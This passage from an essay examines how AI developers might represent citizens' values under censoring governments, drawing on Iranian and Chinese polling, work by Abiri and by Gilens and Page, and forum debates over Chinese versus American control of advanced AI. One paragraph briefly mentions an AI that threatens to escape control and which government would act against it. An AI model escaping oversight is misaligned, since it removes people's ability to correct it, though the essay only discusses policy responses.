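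A government's secret poll deserves more weight when the results embarrass the government. If official polls would show majority opposition 60 percent of the time when most people were opposed, and only 5 percent of the time when they were not, a poll showing majority opposition should raise confidence that most people are opposed from 50 to 92 percent. These probabilities are invented, and any used in practice would be guesses. A developer who dislikes a government could therefore choose numbers that make everything it says worthless as evidence. That would be harder if developers published their assumptions and decided beforehand what would change them.

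Another choice is to postpone the question until citizens can speak freely. Attitudes to zero-Covid shifted noticeably in six months, so values a developer fixed in June would have been out of date by December. Waiting makes most sense for irreversible decisions, such as giving one set of values to a system too powerful to correct. It works badly as a general rule because people need medical advice and schooling now, and a foreign developer who stays away leaves them with state-approved models. Someone would also have to decide when citizens were free enough to speak.

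Finally, a developer could follow Yudkowsky and Arbital in counting all living humans and ignoring states. This would include people left out when only citizens are counted, such as the many Rohingya to whom Myanmar denies citizenship and the foreign workers who make up most of the United Arab Emirates' population. But Iranians are only about 1 percent of humanity, so a simple global majority could decide Iran's headscarf rules with hardly any Iranian support. The scheme therefore needs either limits on what outsiders may decide or an AI that correctly finds that most people would rather leave such matters to those who live with them. And until an AI can learn each person's wishes directly, it will rely on data from the same censored countries.

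For today's chatbots, it seems best to weigh the government's account of its citizens' values against evidence from citizens. This approach uses whatever information exists and makes clear where there is little. It is not enough for a system whose decisions nobody could reverse, because evidence on the most sensitive subjects is so thin that postponing decisions about them would be safer.

### Elected governments and companies

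A defender of one-party rule can point out that elected governments also ignore their voters. Britain's Parliament abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s although most people wanted to keep it, and the British Social Attitudes survey first found support for the death penalty below half in 2014. In the United States, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions and concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little influence independent of the wealthy and organized interests. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those questions, and that the middle got its way nearly half the time when the two groups disagreed.

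AI policy may be another example. *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Americans repeatedly tell pollsters they are skeptical of AI and do not want data centers near their homes. According to the essay, no bill that would meaningfully improve AI safety has passed. That overlooks state laws, such as the one California adopted in 2025, but the essay is right that public concern does not automatically become legislation.

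The objection is a good one against anyone who assumes that elected governments describe their citizens accurately. A developer should check what the British government says about British values too. But British voters could contradict Parliament on hanging without fear. They could campaign for its return and vote for candidates who agreed, and Parliament debated the question repeatedly until 1994. The disagreement was therefore public, whereas the Iranian ministry's figures came out only through a leak. Elected governments also have a mandate, even when they are wrong about what people think.

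AI companies have no such mandate from anyone. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes alignment, or whether a system safely pursues the right goals, from legitimacy, or whether people accept that those in charge have a right to set the goals. A company can write careful rules and let users appeal to an outside panel, as Meta does with its Oversight Board. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company applies its rules, but cannot explain why the company should be making them.

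Abiri recommends that rules for AI come from institutions the public already treats as authoritative, that people receive reasons in terms they recognize, and that they can challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. Denmark's parliament and courts could provide all of this. In China, the institution with recognized authority over AI is the Cyberspace Administration, and citizens cannot effectively challenge its rules on political speech. If a company handed its decisions to that agency, it would gain official approval, but citizens would lose the ability to challenge those decisions. Abiri also defines legitimacy by what the governed believe, which nobody can measure reliably where people are afraid to say they reject an authority.

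A company's lack of a mandate to speak for citizens is a reason for it to claim less authority, but it does not strengthen a government's claim to have that mandate. The company can help individual users with what they ask and, as OpenAI promises to do, tell them what the law has made it leave out. It can also avoid presenting any model as the voice of a nation.

### Chinese and American control of advanced AI

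Some AI company leaders distinguish the Chinese people from their rulers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression and have no say in what their government does. Sam Altman of OpenAI was less careful in *The Washington Post* in 2024, when he warned about nations that "don't share our values", wording that attributes a government's values to everyone it governs.

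The companies' policies affect both the government and the population. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in mainland China, where the government would block it in any case. Since 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. There are security reasons for such rules, but they also deny the technology to many of the people Amodei describes as victims.

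Many people in the industry assume that Chinese control of very advanced AI would be worse than American control. Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither country, asked in the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* whether anybody had justified this assumption. Tomás B. also asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under an AI aligned with "Democracy" or with "Marxism with Chinese characteristics".

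*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay by a non-American on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that Chinese control would be worse, though ordinary people might live fairly well under it. The essay suggests that an unchallengeable Party might even tolerate more dissent because it would have less to fear, but concedes that entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed. It argues that the main loss would be moral progress, since power would stay with a few leaders and an open society is more likely to notice its own mistakes. It cites Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage and became a pluralist democracy, as a sign that the problem lies in the Party's rule more than in Chinese values.

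Taiwan shows that Chinese culture and democracy are compatible, but not what people on the mainland would want, because they have had a different history for more than seventy years. A commenter who leaned slightly toward Chinese control of AI argued that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. A researcher replied with a survey in which 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Both were comparing peoples, but a country's rulers would control the AI, so the figures matter only if those rulers share their people's views or have to respect them.

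*China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* defends Chinese control on grounds that do not depend on values. It argues that the Party is so anxious to keep power that it might act sooner than Washington against an AI that threatened to escape control. It also cites Chinese court rulings protecting workers whom AI could replace as evidence that officials will accept slower adoption for the sake of other goals. However, an American who discovered a danger could more easily warn the public, while a Chinese employee would have to report it to superiors and hope they listened.

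Another reader of that essay doubted that American control would mean democratic control, since whoever held office at the time could use the AI to stay there. That risk is serious, and elections would protect Americans only if they continued after such a system arrived. Chinese citizens could not vote out whoever controlled the AI in either country. A Chinese-controlled AI would probably aim for what the Party says Chinese people want, and an American-controlled one might serve Chinese people only as far as Americans wished. Amodei's distinction is a reason to worry about the Chinese government having such power, but it does not give Americans the authority to decide what Chinese people want.

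### Whether bypassing a government imposes foreign values

A government that is no longer treated as its citizens' spokesman may accuse developers of imposing foreign values. The accusation has some merit. Existing American and Chinese models both answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, and foreign developers would choose the survey questions, the samples and how to weight the responses. Much of the independent evidence about Iran also comes from organizations in Europe and the United States. One is named after Tony Blair, who sent troops into Iraq as British prime minister, so Iranians have reason to question such organizations' motives.

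But asking Iranians about the headscarf does not impose foreign opinions on them, and their own government asked them a similar question. Outsiders can respect Walzer's presumption against invading a country and still listen to its people. Governments also adopt foreign ideas, as the Chinese Communist Party does by governing in the name of Marxism, which came from Europe. Whether people can examine and reject an idea matters more than where it came from.

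A developer that says it works from citizens' views should be ready to accept answers it dislikes. Foreign news coverage of zero-Covid tended to stress its economic and social costs, and an outsider might have taken the protesters' boldest slogans for the whole country's view. In Wang's surveys, worry about economic disruption was only weakly related to people's attitudes, and concern about health mattered much more. A developer that had assumed Chinese people secretly wanted what Western commentators wanted would have misrepresented them.

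Iranian opinion also doesn't fit neatly into Western categories. In the leaked official poll, 73 percent wanted religion separate from the state, while in the Maryland survey about three-quarters wanted policymakers to take religious teachings into account. Differences in method may explain some of the gap, but a person can consistently want the clergy out of government and still want politicians to have a religious conscience. A model that treated this person as a Western secularist would misrepresent her views almost as badly as one that followed the judiciary chief.
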